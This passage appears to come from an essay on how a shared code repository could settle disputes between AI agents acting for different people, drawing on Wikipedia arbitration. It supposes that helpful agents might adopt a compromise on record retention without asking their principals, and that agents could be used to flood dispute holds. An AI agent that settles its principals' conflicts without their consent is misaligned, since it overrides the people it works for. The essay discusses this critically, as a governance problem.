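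Unlike the developers in ParallACT's tasks, real principals can want things that no single program can provide. Suppose that Priya is responsible for preventing fraud at an online shop and wants the program to keep login records for 90 days. Omar is responsible for privacy and wants it to delete them after 30. Each sends an agent. Under the stricter form of MPAC, the morning might go like this:

```
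10:00  Priya's agent announces: keep login records for 90 days
10:02  Omar's agent announces: delete login records after 30 days
10:02  The coordinator reports a conflict over settings.py
10:03  Both agents dispute it
10:04  Omar's agent passes it to the arbiter, the head of engineering
10:34  The time limit passes and the coordinator freezes settings.py
14:10  The arbiter rules and the coordinator lifts the freeze
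```

Neither agent has changed anything by 10:34, so the old setting stays in force. But the existing software defines a disputed area by file, so the freeze also prevents anyone from changing the other settings in `settings.py` until the afternoon.

A useful test of what the agents may settle themselves is whether both requests can still be met in full.

| Decision | Can the agents settle it? |
|---|---|
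| Which agent edits the file first | Yes |
| What to call the setting | Yes, if the project has no rule about it |
| Whether to keep records for 30 or 90 days | No, because one principal has to give way |
| Whether to remove names after 30 days and keep the rest for 90 | They can propose it, but both principals have to agree |

Agents are most likely to overstep in the case in the last row. Because the compromise looks reasonable, two agents trained to be helpful may well adopt it without asking. But Priya may need the names to trace a thief, and Omar may have a legal duty that also covers the remaining data. Neither agent will have this information unless somebody has written it down.

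The agents can still help Priya and Omar decide quickly. They can confirm that no existing setting satisfies both requests, list the code that depends on the records, and ask the two of them one short question. If Priya and Omar can't agree, someone with authority over both, such as the head of engineering, has to choose. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee would be a poor model for this role because it avoids ruling on content, and how long to keep records is a question of content. The editor who closes a request for comment is a better model, although the head of engineering can choose an answer even when the participants are evenly split.

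Software can sometimes settle a dispute by offering both choices, whereas an encyclopedia article has to show everyone the same text. If Priya and Omar had been arguing over whether a report lists the newest or oldest orders first, each could have had their own setting. Strangers who share an open-source project can go further and each keep a separate version. Both solutions add work, because somebody has to maintain and test every option, and a project that settled all its disputes this way would soon be very hard to change.

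### Rulings that take weeks

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee normally waits 48 hours before opening a case. A company merging 30,000 changes a day would merge 60,000 in that time. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's latest rule on AI-written text, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor. By the time a committee ruled on an agent's conduct, whoever runs the agent would probably have replaced its model.

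Copying the committee's timetable would therefore be a mistake, but a slow ruling does less harm if somebody can stop the disputed work at once. The committee stopped such work with its temporary order on date links, and administrators can do the same in contentious topics without asking it. A repository's server could hold a disputed change within seconds.

A quick hold can be abused, though, because someone who prefers the existing version can have an agent file objections all day with almost no effort. People already do something similar on a small scale. In 2012, as The Signpost reported, one review by the committee closed more than a month late, and a comment on the case blamed one party's stream of private submissions and procedural manoeuvres for two or three weeks of the delay. A repository should limit how many disputes each principal can have open and how much evidence they can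 submit. One page from each side would usually be enough.

The arbiter's time is the other limit. If 1% of 30,000 daily changes led to a dispute, and each dispute took ten minutes to decide, people would spend 50 hours a day on rulings. Agents would have to settle most disputes, perhaps with an AI arbiter for minor ones and a right of appeal to a person. Each human ruling should go into the written instructions that every agent reads, so that other agents don't raise the same question. Wikipedia's arbitrators get some of this benefit by stating general principles, so a ruling about television episodes could also apply to bots and dates.

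### Whether a sanction means anything to an agent

An agent may not remember a ban from one session to the next, so penalizing the agent can keep it out but can't be relied on to deter it. Any deterrent has to affect the principal. The project might cut the number of pull requests the principal can have open, require a person to read all of them, or suspend all of the principal's agents together.

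Such limits should be easier to enforce than Betacommand's, because the server can refuse a sixth pull request from a principal whose limit is five. As in Farmbrough's case, they are weakest when a principal who has lost the right to use agents runs one through a personal account.

It's also unclear how an agent could regain access it had lost. Ohconfucius, an editor whom the date case had barred from using automation in articles, asked the committee in 2010 to relax the restriction. Two arbitrators praised the quality of his work since the ruling, and the committee lifted the restriction entirely, according to *No cases this week; Date delinking sanctions reduced for one party* (Bayer and Ohconfucius, 2010), a report he co-wrote. His year of good editing was fair evidence because he was still the same person. An agent's past pull requests are much weaker evidence if its principal has just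 changed the model. The principal's own record of answering complaints and repairing damage would be a better basis for restoring access.
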